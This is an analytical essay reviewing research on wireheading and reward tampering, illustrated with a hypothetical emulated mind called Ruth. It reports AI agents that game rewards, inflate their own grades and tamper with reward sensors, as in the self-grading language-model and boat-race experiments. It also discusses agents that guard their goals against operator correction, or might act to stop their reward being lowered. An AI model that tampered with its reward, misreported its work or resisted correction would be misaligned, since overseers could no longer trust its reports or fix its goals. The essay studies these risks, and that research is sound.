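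In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) applies the idea to himself, writing that he avoids methamphetamine addiction because he values his health and his wife now and can foresee that he would stop valuing them as an addict. This is a good description of judging by present values, and presumably many people avoid drugs for this reason. But it describes someone who has never been addicted. The woman with the thalamic electrode kept stimulating herself even though she understood what it was doing to her health and her family.

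### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's approach requires someone to specify what the agent should care about, which is hard when the goal is something like making people happy. Rewards are easier to provide, since a person only has to say how satisfied she is with the result. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to combine utility functions with rewards. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't yet know, and tries to maximise that function instead of the reward.

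This doesn't solve the problem on its own, because the agent can tamper with the evidence. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess agent that considers two possible utility functions, both of which assign 0 to a neutral position. The correct one assigns −1 to losing, and the agent gives it a probability of two-thirds. The other assigns 1 to losing and has a probability of one-third. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent expects a value of 1 from doing this, compared with 0 from a neutral position, so it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unrestricted agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would.

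Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has one set of beliefs about the reward it will see in a state *s*, written *B*(*r* | *s*), and another about the reward that the true utility function would give there, written *C*(*r* | *s*). It may take an action only if, in every state *s* to which the action might lead,

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*) for every possible reward *r*.

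If the chess agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, it is certain to see a reward of 1, but it thinks there is only a one-third chance that the true utility function would give 1. Because these probabilities differ, the agent isn't allowed to do this. It is allowed to lose without touching the sensor, but the expected value of that is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it prefers the neutral position.

The restriction still lets the agent learn. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change a person's belief about whether it contains milk, but seeing milk there should. A self-deluding action is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

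Ruth could make the chess agent's mistake by concluding, after a wonderful week at 100, that bliss was what she had wanted all along. She could have predicted that she would feel wonderful at 100 regardless of what was good for her, so the feeling isn't evidence about her true values. A mind that applied Everitt and Hutter's test would notice this before it used the control.

They also tried the idea in a toy program with 20 states, some of which falsified the reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always went to a state that showed it the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the restriction left their own agent with only honest states to choose from. This experiment checks the mathematics and is not evidence about complex minds. Their proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the two sets of beliefs already agree wherever the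 agent's sensor is honest. They do not settle how to arrange this reliably. The restriction also does not protect the agent from tampering by somebody else.

### Exploiting, protecting or ignoring changes

Most designers want to be able to correct an agent's reward function, so an agent that defends its goals against every change is also a problem. In the paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues added this problem to their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward for each object can be 1 or −1, and the agent can flip either value by stepping on a special tile. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. A user standing in the grid will correct the mistake if the agent walks past.

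An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both values to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. A second agent judges plans by its current reward function and takes into account how changing that function would affect its later actions. It therefore protects the function by avoiding both the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks. A third agent also judges plans by its current reward function, but plans as though that function will control all its later actions, even if the function is changed. It therefore has no reason to touch the tiles or avoid the user. When it walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake in its reward function, and it gathers diamonds.

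This last agent has the same blind spot as the ignorant agent in the 2016 paper. The blind spot was dangerous there because the agent might damage itself without caring, but here it is useful because it lets people correct the agent. Which design is better depends on whether mistakes in the original reward function are a greater danger than accidents. The ignoring agent would not resist an operator setting its mood to 100, and afterwards it would act on its new motivation.

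A protective mind would resist the operator, but it would defend bad values as firmly as good ones. If a software fault had already made Ruth want nothing but the feeling at 100, protecting her present values would mean protecting that desire. Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention a related difficulty with realistic agents. An agent whose goal is supposed to change as it learns may edit itself to stop learning, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if that goal never changes.

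The protective agent's behaviour also depends on the assumptions that the reward function does not affect the world directly, contain information about how the world works, or reward its own future contents. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

### When foresight isn't enough

The theorem about realistic agents shows that such an agent won't change its utility function for the worse, but not that it will leave its rewards alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge that their chess agent might still rewrite the chess program to give a high reward without a win. If the agent's current goal is to receive reward, this would achieve it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is useful. Ring and Orseau note that it would also still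 use the delusion box.

Goal preservation makes matters worse for a mind like this, because a reinforcement-learning agent that judges by its present values will keep its goal of receiving reward, use the box to satisfy it, and refuse any edit that would make it care about something else. Hibbard's model-based utility does not help if what the mind cares about is its own mood. Ruth's mood is part of the world, and an accurate model would show that the control really raises it.

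Ruth probably cares about other things besides her mood. Let *w* be the share of her present concern that is for her mood, with the rest for her work and her friends. Suppose that in each of the ten steps of the earlier example, ordinary life scores 0.6 both for her mood and for the rest, so leaving the control alone is worth 6 in total. If she moves it to 100 and neglects everything else, her mood scores 1 a step and the rest scores 0, for a total of 10*w*. She will use the control if *w* is more than 0.6. A mind can therefore choose to collapse into self-stimulation even when it judges entirely by its present values and foresees exactly what will happen.

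The threshold falls as the control becomes more powerful. If the control could make her mood worth 5 a step, the total would be 50*w*, and she would use it if more than 12% of her concern was for her mood. This assumes she values each additional unit of pleasure as much as the last. Someone satisfied with a moderately good mood would have much less reason to go further. The issue mostly doesn't arise in the formal models because they limit utility to a range from 0 to 1, but nobody knows whether a digital mind's pleasure would have such a limit.

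A mistaken picture of the world can also lead a mind to choose an edit it would otherwise reject. Hibbard's example is a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in serious ways much simpler than wireheading. That may be true of mistakes about ordinary objects, but a mind could be wrong about how a new feeling would affect it even if it understood nearly everything else.

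Suppose only 30% of Ruth's concern is for her mood. If she knew she would stop working at 100, the control would be worth 3 to her, and she would leave it alone. If she were sure she would carry on as before, it would be worth 3 for her mood plus 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 for everything else, or 7.2 in total. She will use the control if she thinks the chance of carrying on is above about 71%. If she uses it and then stops working, she will end up with half of what she would have had by leaving it alone.

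A digital mind could also lose its aims through a routine improvement to its model of the world. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that calculates its reward from its own beliefs, stored as numbers. One version of its model might store 90% confidence that something is true as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still reads the numbers the old way, it will reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

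Finally, real minds don't always carry out the best plan. The realistic agent in the theorem starts with a perfect plan and follows it without effort. Real learning systems often need to try things at random, because otherwise they may never discover better options. If an agent picks at random from a hundred actions on 1% of its steps, and one of those actions changes its utility function to a constant 1, it has about a 63% chance of making that change within 10,000 steps. Afterwards it will have no reason to change back, because nothing could be better by its new utility function.

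The theorem also leaves out changes that the agent did not make itself, so it can't be used to predict what Ruth would do after a software fault had held her at 100 for an hour. Judging by present values would protect her before the fault, but afterwards it would protect her only if the hour had not changed her values. That is doubtful for any mind whose values keep changing with the rewards it receives.

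## Theories of minds that learn what to want from reward

Olds's rats had to press the pedal before they could want to press it. The agents in the formal models could work out what an edit would do, but they started with a utility function and kept it unless they chose to replace it. Ruth, an emulated human, can also think ahead, if imperfectly, but she learned most of her values from experience. She cares about auditing partly because, over many years, solving a client's puzzle felt good. She judges her plans by values like this one, and every pleasant or painful experience changes those values a little. She could refuse the control today after careful thought and judge it by different values next week.

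Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn the way human brains do, has a theory of how such a mind comes to want things, including its own reward. Much of it is conjecture about the brain, but it is specific enough to show where the danger would lie.

### How desires attach to ideas

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two kinds of learning that happen in parallel throughout a person's life. One improves her understanding of the world. For example, she can learn that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without any change in what she wants. The other changes her desires. If she finds a new activity very pleasant, she will want to do it again. What she finds pleasant depends on her reward function, which in humans makes pain bad and food good during hunger, and includes various social drives.

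An earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, compares this arrangement to an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon can see how much the agent desires what is happening and how much reward it brings. If the agent gives something 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desire. But the demon doesn't understand the world, so it can't look for the real cause of a reward and may adjust the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. Researchers call the problem of working out what caused a reward "credit assignment".

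On this account, a mind can only want things it has an idea of. Ruth could not have wanted the control before she had some idea of it, however much she would have enjoyed using it. A mind can also credit the wrong idea for what it feels. Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she had found love, and discovered that evening that she was coming down with flu.

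This affects what we should expect if a software fault holds Ruth at 100 for an hour. If she was checking invoices and knew nothing about the control, much of the credit would go to the invoices, and she might come away with a strong liking for invoices and no interest in her settings. Byrnes imagines a similar case, in which an experimenter secretly stimulates a person's brain whenever she looks at wispy clouds. She would come to like looking at clouds, and she wouldn't immediately stop if the experimenter told her about the device. Ruth would be in more danger if she found out about the control during the hour, because she would be thinking about it while the reward was arriving. Either way, some credit would probably go to the thought of how good she felt, since that would be hard not to notice.

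### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes between weak and strong wireheading drives. A mind with a weak drive wants a higher reward signal, other things equal, while a mind with a strong drive would do anything to get it. In the earlier essay, he defined the strong drive even more strictly, as caring about nothing else in the universe.

He thinks a weak drive for reward is very hard to avoid. To want reward, a mind needs an idea of reward, or of feeling good, and that idea has to get some credit. Any mind that can reflect on itself is likely to have the idea, and when a reward arrives, it will sometimes be thinking about how good it feels. Preventing the drive would take special measures, such as finding the idea of reward inside the mind and fixing its desirability at neutral.

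A strong drive to wirehead would require the idea of reward to get all the credit, but in practice food and friendship get some too. Byrnes also argues that the idea of reward should get less credit than one might expect, because credit may go mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, and a person only notices afterwards that she feels good. The brain may also favour simple sights and tastes over abstract ideas when it assigns credit, though he is less sure how this works.

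His most interesting reason is that the first idea to predict a reward tends to keep the credit for it. A child learns early that candy is rewarding. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the pleasure of candy. Suppose that candy brings a reward of 1 and she already values it at 1, while she gives the brain signals a value of 0. The reward exceeds her prediction by

1 − (1 + 0) = 0,

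so there is no surprise left to make the signals desirable. She knows that they predict the reward just as well as candy does, but she still wants candy.

Byrnes makes a comparison with ordinary people, nearly all of whom want to feel good and also care about other things. He acknowledges that feeling good is not quite the same as having a high reward signal in the brain. The comparison is still good evidence about how Ruth would start out, because she inherits desires formed in a human life, but weaker evidence about how she would end up, because the original Ruth never had a mood control.

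Byrnes calls a strong drive trivially easy to avoid, since by his definition a mind needs to care about only one other thing. But a weak drive can be enough for collapse if the control offers enough pleasure and the mind's other attachments don't outweigh it. In the ten-step example in the last section, Ruth did not want reward at any cost, but she used the control once more than 60% of her concern was for her mood, or more than 12% if the control was powerful enough.

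### The first press

A weak drive can also grow. In the forum discussion *AGI and Wireheading*, Byrnes argues that the order in which a mind encounters rewards matters a great deal. People with families would be horrified at the thought of neglecting them for brain stimulation, while people addicted to brain stimulation might be horrified at giving it up for a family. He admits the example is oversimplified.

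His explanation is that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, only memorise which patterns of activity in the cortex have led to reward. If a person has never stimulated her brain, the thought "I am going to wirehead now" matches nothing in this memory. The thought "I am going to feel really good" does match something, but it motivates her less strongly, and concern for her family can outweigh it. Once she has tried stimulation, her memory links the thought of doing it again directly to an enormous reward.

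A simple learning rule shows how abrupt this change could be:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*).

Here *V* is the value that the mind gives to an act, *r* is the reward that the act brings, and α is the learning rate, the share of the gap between them that the mind closes each time. The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose Ruth values work at 1. She has heard that the control feels wonderful, but hearsay has little effect on her desires, so she values pressing it at only 0.5. Its true reward is 10, and α is 0.3. After a single press, its value to her is

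0.5 + 0.3 × (10 − 0.5) = 3.35,

well above the value of work. A second press would raise it to about 5.3. Slower learning would give her a little more room. At a learning rate of 0.01, the control would overtake work on the sixth press, but any rate above about 0.053 would be enough to do it in one.

Foresight can keep a mind from stimulating itself the first time. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted, a strategy he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Similarly, he writes in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* that if a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, he would not protect his feelings by making himself believe that the moon was a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan by what he cares about now, which is the real moon. One commenter replied that humans "fail at this all the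 time".

After the first press, Ruth may foresee the consequences as clearly as before and still choose differently. Suppose she expects that using the control will make her neglect her friend, which she values at −2. Before the first press, the whole plan is worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so she goes to work. Afterwards, she expects the same neglect and minds it just as much, but the plan is worth 3.35 − 2 = 1.35, so she presses again. If she valued the neglect at −3, she would go back to work after one press, when the plan was worth 0.35, but not after two, when it was worth about 2.3. So somebody with strong attachments might stop after one experiment and wrongly conclude that another would be safe.

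The realistic value function from the formal models therefore gives Ruth only temporary protection, because after a press her present values favour the control.

The rule also suggests that staying away may not be a cure. If Ruth's friend disconnected the control and Ruth kept trying it without reward, its value would fall from 3.35 to about 0.8 after four attempts. The rats likewise soon stopped pressing when the current went off. But if Ruth avoided the control for a year, its value would remain at 3.35, because the rule changes a value only when the mind acts on it. Real brains are more complicated, and people may lose interest in other ways.

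The example probably exaggerates how decisive one trial would be. After two weeks of stimulation, 40% of Pascoli and colleagues' mice still cut back sharply when it began to hurt. Some of the Parkinson's patients used their remote controls sparingly for years, though their stimulation was not meant to produce pleasure. The result also depends on the control being ten times as rewarding as work, and nobody knows what the true ratio would be.

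The first press would be most dangerous for a mind that had not yet learned to care about much else. Byrnes expects engineers to discover very quickly that a "baby" AI with easy access to its reward will use it and do nothing else. He says "maybe, maybe not" about an "adult" AI that understands what the access would do. Ruth would be an adult as soon as she was switched on. An AI that learned everything from scratch would start as a baby, so its designers would have to keep it away from its reward for longer.

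### Does a learner aim at its reward?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people who expect wireheading by default have misunderstood what reward does. Reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it, and in his view this gives a learner no automatic reason to care about the reward itself. He imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a trash can. The AI is probably processing information about trash when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its tendency to deal with trash.

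Later, the AI might learn that the button exists and what it does. But it has never received a reward for thinking about the button, so it has no motive to seize it. If the AI wants trash put away, it has a motive to leave the button alone, because using it would turn the AI into one that presses buttons instead of putting trash away. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. They have learned to care about things such as their dogs, and they don't want to stop caring about them.

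Some theorems seem to prove Turner wrong, because they guarantee that certain learning algorithms will eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the theorems assume far more exploration than any real mind could do, and that an AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, he argues, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would eventually cross the world to get it.

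Turner accepts that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose the enjoyment of a pizza without the pizza over eating one without enjoying it, unless they were really hungry. This is a weak wireheading drive in Byrnes's sense.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that training favours whatever earns the most reward. A trainer will sometimes reward the wrong thing, and an AI that aims at reward will then earn more of it than one that aims at the task. Over a long period of training, these mistakes should push a sophisticated AI towards aiming at reward. The writer Gwern also disagreed with Turner, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, and argued that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward. One answer to that question uses neuroscience to argue that any smart enough learner will aim at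 reward, and that Turner's claims about present AI systems don't apply to the more capable ones that people worry about.

Turner has since narrowed his argument to methods that adjust an AI's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a model of the world. In 2025 he also acknowledged overlooking that language models learn from huge amounts of text before their training with rewards begins, so they may already be able to think about reward when they first receive it.

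Ruth differs from the systems Turner analysed most closely because she plans and has always known about pleasure, so Christiano's argument should apply to her quite well. People have many chances to get a reward without the thing it normally accompanies, such as from insincere compliments or sweets with no nutritional value. Yet most people still care about their families and their work in middle age. That suggests the push towards reward exists but acts slowly in humans, or that other parts of their make-up counteract it.

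The dispute matters less once a mind has pressed the button. Turner expects an AI that presses it while exploring early in training to become more likely to press it again, and he would keep the button away from the AI until it could foresee the effects of pressing it. Byrnes draws the same conclusion about "baby" AIs.

### How motivation hacking could begin

In both Byrnes's and Turner's accounts, a mind has some protection before its first press because it has not yet learned to value the control. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to doubt how strong that protection is. It distinguishes several ways a mind's goals can change. In motivation drift, the mind's preferences change as it learns, as when a person comes to like mushrooms. In representation drift, its preferences stay the same but its understanding of the world changes, so somebody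 who decides that cows count as pets may start protecting them. Motivation hacking is a deliberate edit that makes goals easier to satisfy, and it includes the kind of wireheading that Ruth's control makes possible.

One example of motivation hacking is a hypothetical implant that would put a person in a permanent state of ecstasy, in which every moment seemed profound and beautiful. It would switch off long enough for her to look after her body. She would refuse it if she judged it by her present goals, but accept it if she added up her future rewards.

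A human might do either, and Herd and colleagues explain why. Predicting an action's results and comparing them with one's goals takes a lot of computation, so people seem to do it for only some decisions. For others they rely on values learned from past rewards. People can attach such values to very abstract ideas, including "doing rewarding new things". Somebody who has never used a wireheading machine has still enjoyed many new pleasures, and learned from them that new pleasures are worth having.

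This is a problem for the assumption that Ruth would value the control at only 0.5 before she tried it. If her past pleasures led her to value it at 1.5, she would choose it over work the first time, without any accident or mistake about how it would feel. People probably differ in this. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, says that imagining himself taking it leaves him mostly unmoved, but other people are curious enough to try it.

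The same tendency to attach value to new ideas makes human goals more stable. Herd and colleagues mention a Christian who loses his faith but still believes in helping the poor. He may at first have helped them to please God, but helping has become valuable to him in itself. An AI with a few goals fixed in its code would be harder to tempt with new pleasures, but it would have no such backup if it came to misunderstand one of those goals. A designer would have to weigh these risks, while an emulation would inherit the human tendency to value new ideas.

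Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which quick, learned values guide a mind's thoughts, but actions such as editing its own motivation require a full prediction of the consequences. They worry that predicting the consequences of every thought would be too slow. Doing so only for edits would take much less time, because edits should be rare. A rule like this could stop Ruth from pressing the control on impulse after a bad day. It would help her less after a first press, because she would judge even a perfect prediction by values that the press had changed.

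### Raising mood without rewarding an act

A press is dangerous mainly because the reward comes straight after it and so reinforces the thought of pressing. A steady rise in mood that doesn't depend on anything Ruth does should reinforce much less. Suppose an engineer raises her resting mood while her program is paused, and this adds 10 to her reward for everything she does, so that work brings 11 instead of 1. Once she has learned the new values, her preferences are the same as before, because every option has gained the same amount. That includes opening her settings, so she has no special reason to keep going back to them.

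While she was learning, she might be too keen on whatever she happened to do first. If she worked on the first day after the change, the value of work would rise to 1 + 0.3 × (11 − 1) = 4. A walk with her friend, which she had not tried since the change, would still be valued at 0.9. The effect would wear off as she did other things, though it might take a long time if she rarely did anything but work.

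An edit could in principle bypass learning by raising Ruth's mood without changing the reward signal she learns from. No act would then become more attractive to her, even briefly. But nobody knows whether an engineer could separate mood from the reward signal in an emulated brain, because the relation between pleasure and the brain's learning signals is still unclear.

The evidence from animals and patients fits this distinction but doesn't test it directly. The rats under constant stimulation ate and gained weight, and the Parkinson's patient who grew fond of his stimulator seems to have enjoyed the switching, not the steady current.

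If Ruth moved the control herself, the rise in mood would follow an act again. She could weaken the connection by having the control raise her mood slowly, say by one point a day, so that no moment brought much surprise. Undoing the change could be harder, because if she turned the control down and her mood dropped at once, she would associate the drop with the thought of turning it down and be less willing to try again.

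A large enough rise in reward might also interfere with her thinking. In Byrnes's account, the brain keeps a thought if it scores well and drops it if it scores badly. If the edit raised the score of every thought, she might keep bad plans along with good ones. He thinks planning would become impossible if the signal were stuck at a very high level, which may be why people can't think clearly during an intense drug high. He also says a digital mind might be able to think normally at any level of reward. In that case, a mind at 100 could still make careful plans, including plans to stop anyone from lowering its reward.

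## Experiments with AI systems that control their own reward

Byrnes and Turner both expect that a learner will keep pressing its reward button if it reaches the button too early. Researchers can test this on small AI systems by giving a program some control over its own reward, training it, and comparing the result with that of a program without such control.

An early demonstration, *AIXIJS* (Aslanides 2016), is a software demo written for a master's thesis. It puts small working versions of AIXI, the idealised agent behind Ring and Orseau's delusion box, in mazes, where the agent normally searches for a tile that dispenses reward. In one version, a second tile lets the agent alter its own senses so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language can safely represent. The agent, which could plan six steps ahead, searched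 normally until the new tile came within six steps, then headed straight for it. After that, every action gave the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful again.

Unlike Olds's rats, this agent went for the tile without ever having tried it, so it must already have predicted correctly what the tile would do. Aslanides built the demo to illustrate that wireheading is almost by definition rational for an agent that wants only reward, so the outcome was never in doubt. We can learn more by starting with a system that has no such plan and seeing what training does to it.

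### When a model's own grade becomes its reward

Developers increasingly have language models judge their own work and use those judgments in training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested what happens when the judgment is also the reward. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence each. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round the model produced an answer and received a reward. Training then made that output more likely if the reward was above the recent average, and less likely if it was below.

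Africa and Ting compared three conditions. In the Control condition, the reward was an outside score for the model's answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still only the outside score. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was its reward. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them must come from control over the reward, not from self-assessment.

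The difference was greatest for summaries. Llama's reward and accuracy were both about 0.20 when it trained on the outside score, but when it trained on its own grades, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was close to zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic.

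More than half of the inflation in summary grades, 0.55, was therefore present even when grades earned nothing, and control over the reward added about 0.37. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence, but part of it may come from the outside score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words would score badly, and a model that gave it 0.7 would not be very wrong.

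They also conclude that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks, perhaps because a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when the model is unsure how well it will do. But the cap on grades could produce the same pattern. No grade can exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20, while a model with 5% accuracy can inflate them by up to 0.95.

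Africa and Ting also prove a result about when manipulation should win. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that three conditions hold:

- Some manipulating action always brings an observed reward of 1.
- Work on the task brings an average reward of at most *r*, which is less than 1.
- The manipulating action is available in every state.

Like the hedonistic agent in the formal models, an agent that manipulates at every step collects 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that works for one step and manipulates from then on collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

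1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*.

So the agent loses at least 0.8 in reward for each step it works if work earns 0.2, and at least 0.1 if work earns 0.9. Ruth's control would meet all three conditions if she cared only about her mood and nobody ever took the control away. If her owners would switch her off for not working, the third condition would fail, because she couldn't press the control once she was off.

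The proof covers only the grade, not the answer. A model that gives its summary a 1 earns the same reward whether the summary is excellent or nonsense. This may explain why the two models behaved differently. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks when it graded itself, but Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Mistral could probably already do arithmetic, and nothing in the training happened to destroy the ability. Each update strengthened the answer together with the grade that followed it, so bad summaries with high grades also became more likely, and over 500 rounds a model could easily drift away from the task. Africa and Ting suggest instead that a capable model may treat manipulation and good work as two sources of reward that add up, but this seems less likely because good work earned nothing in this condition.

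As expected, the experiment confirms that training a model on a signal it writes itself selects for high values of that signal. The procedure reinforces whatever behavior precedes a high number, and would do so even in a model with no knowledge of the reward. Neither model had to weigh a future of perfect grades against a future of good summaries, as Ruth would weigh a life at 100 against her friends and her audits. The models are also small, and inflating a grade is about the simplest form of manipulation. Africa and Ting expect a different problem from more capable systems, which might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect their reward, because a good report could influence whether people trust or deploy them.

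### Settling for relief when solving pays more

In the Selfgrade condition, manipulation earned the model the most reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) examined a case where it did not. The agents were small neural networks that learned from scratch in two mazes. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving the maze earns up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions, and failing earns nothing.

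Metoyer also gave the agents three needs, which work a little like hunger. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step, up to a limit of 1. Seeing something new relieves the first, picking up an object relieves the second, and opening a door relieves the third. The agent's total drive is the sum of the squares of its needs,

*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²,

which begins at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in *D*, or a penalty if *D* has risen. In half of the comparison, one of the agent's seven actions also reset all three needs to zero. In the other half, the same action did nothing.

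The reset looks tempting, but the reward from relief has a firm limit. Over an episode of *n* steps, the agent collects

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₙ₋₁ − *D*ₙ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₙ,

which can never be more than 0.75, because *D* can't fall below zero. The limit also holds when later rewards count for less. However often an agent presses the reset, then, an episode in which it fails to solve the maze is worth at most 0.75. A typical DoorKey maze takes 17 steps to solve by the shortest route, which pays 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98. An agent that presses once at the start and then solves the maze gets nearly 0.75 + 0.98 = 1.73, minus a little for needs that grow back on the way. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each maze and found that, with the reset available and later rewards discounted, the best route always earned at least 1.46. It pressed the reset once or twice and still finished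 the job.

The agents did not learn to do this. Across four DoorKey settings, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the maze when the reset was unavailable, but only 2 of 80 did when it was available. In KeyCorridor, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. Metoyer also trained DoorKey agents that had no needs and others that were penalized for each press. The table shows results for one group of settings, in which each need grew by 1/160 per step.

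| What the agent had | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 | No reset |
| Task reward and needs | 20 of 20 | No reset |
| Needs and a free reset | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| Needs and a reset costing 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| Needs and a reset costing 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| Needs and a reset costing 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

The needs helped the agent while it could relieve them only by acting in the maze, because it got rewards for picking up keys and opening doors. Once it could relieve them directly, it did worse than an agent with no needs.

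These agents did not press the reset very often. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14.3% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on only 6 to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27% when they grew faster. The rest of their behaviour was close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes, opened the door in about one in six, and wandered until time nearly ran out. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their needs stayed low and they collected 93 to 96% of the greatest possible reward from relief, but their total reward was less than half of what the best solutions earned. Metoyer cautiously concludes that the learning method failed to learn the task, rather than learning to tamper.

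Metoyer's untested explanation is that the reset left agents with no need to learn anything. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which already keeps its needs close to zero. The reward for solving the maze arrives rarely and by luck, and the frequent small rewards from the reset may mask it. The training records fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with a free reset reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before they declined, and the other 70 never acquired a habit of solving mazes that the reset could have displaced.

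This is close to what Byrnes predicts for a "baby" AI with access to its reward. An AI that had to learn its job while it had the control might never find out that the job was worth doing. This problem matters much less for Ruth, who could already audit accounts before she found the control. The best policy in these mazes, which is to use the control once and then go to work, is even an encouraging model for her.

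Subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each press of the reset worked when the penalty was 0.1, but mostly didn't at 0.01. The size of the losses may explain the difference. A random agent that presses 91 times an episode loses about 9 points at the higher penalty, twelve times the most it could gain from relief. At the lower penalty it loses about 0.9, not much more than the 0.75 it can gain. Even at 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once an episode. All 20 solved the maze, though they learned more slowly than agents without a reset. Metoyer had predicted in writing beforehand that most agents would keep pressing at this penalty and that only three of the 20 would solve DoorKey. This was one of nine hypotheses, out of 23, that failed. The penalty worked because the designer set it and the agent could not change it.

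Agents without a reset could also get stuck. When needs grew quickly, many DoorKey agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved one need. The other two needs rose nearly to their limits, so the agents lost more than they gained. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 runs ended this way, but none did at 1/160. In KeyCorridor, the habit appeared early in training and then faded.

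Larger systems can also settle for less reward than they could earn. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on a boat race in which the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, earning about 22 points when full laps would have earned about 50. They found the easy points at once and never tried a lap, so training could not reinforce laps. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) fell into the same loop as smaller ones. The agents gamed the reward without altering the process that produced it, so this isn't wireheading, but it supports Metoyer's point that a learner can get stuck on an exploit that isn't worth having.

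Metoyer's results come from two simple mazes and a single learning method with nearly the same settings. That method encourages some random behaviour, and nobody has tested whether less encouragement would have helped the agents avoid this outcome. The agents also could not consider whether to use the reset, because they had no representation of it until they had pressed it, and none of what they were missing.

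### Models that nobody trained on the signal

A language model already knows a great deal, so researchers can give it access to a control and see what it does before any training on the reward. Çağatan and Zhao did this with nine small grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 to test the safety of learning agents. In some of these worlds, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao ran four models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, for 100 episodes in each world. The prompts listed the possible actions but did not explain the goal.

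One world offers a version of the delusion box. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every tomato look watered.

| Model | Reward the agent saw | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

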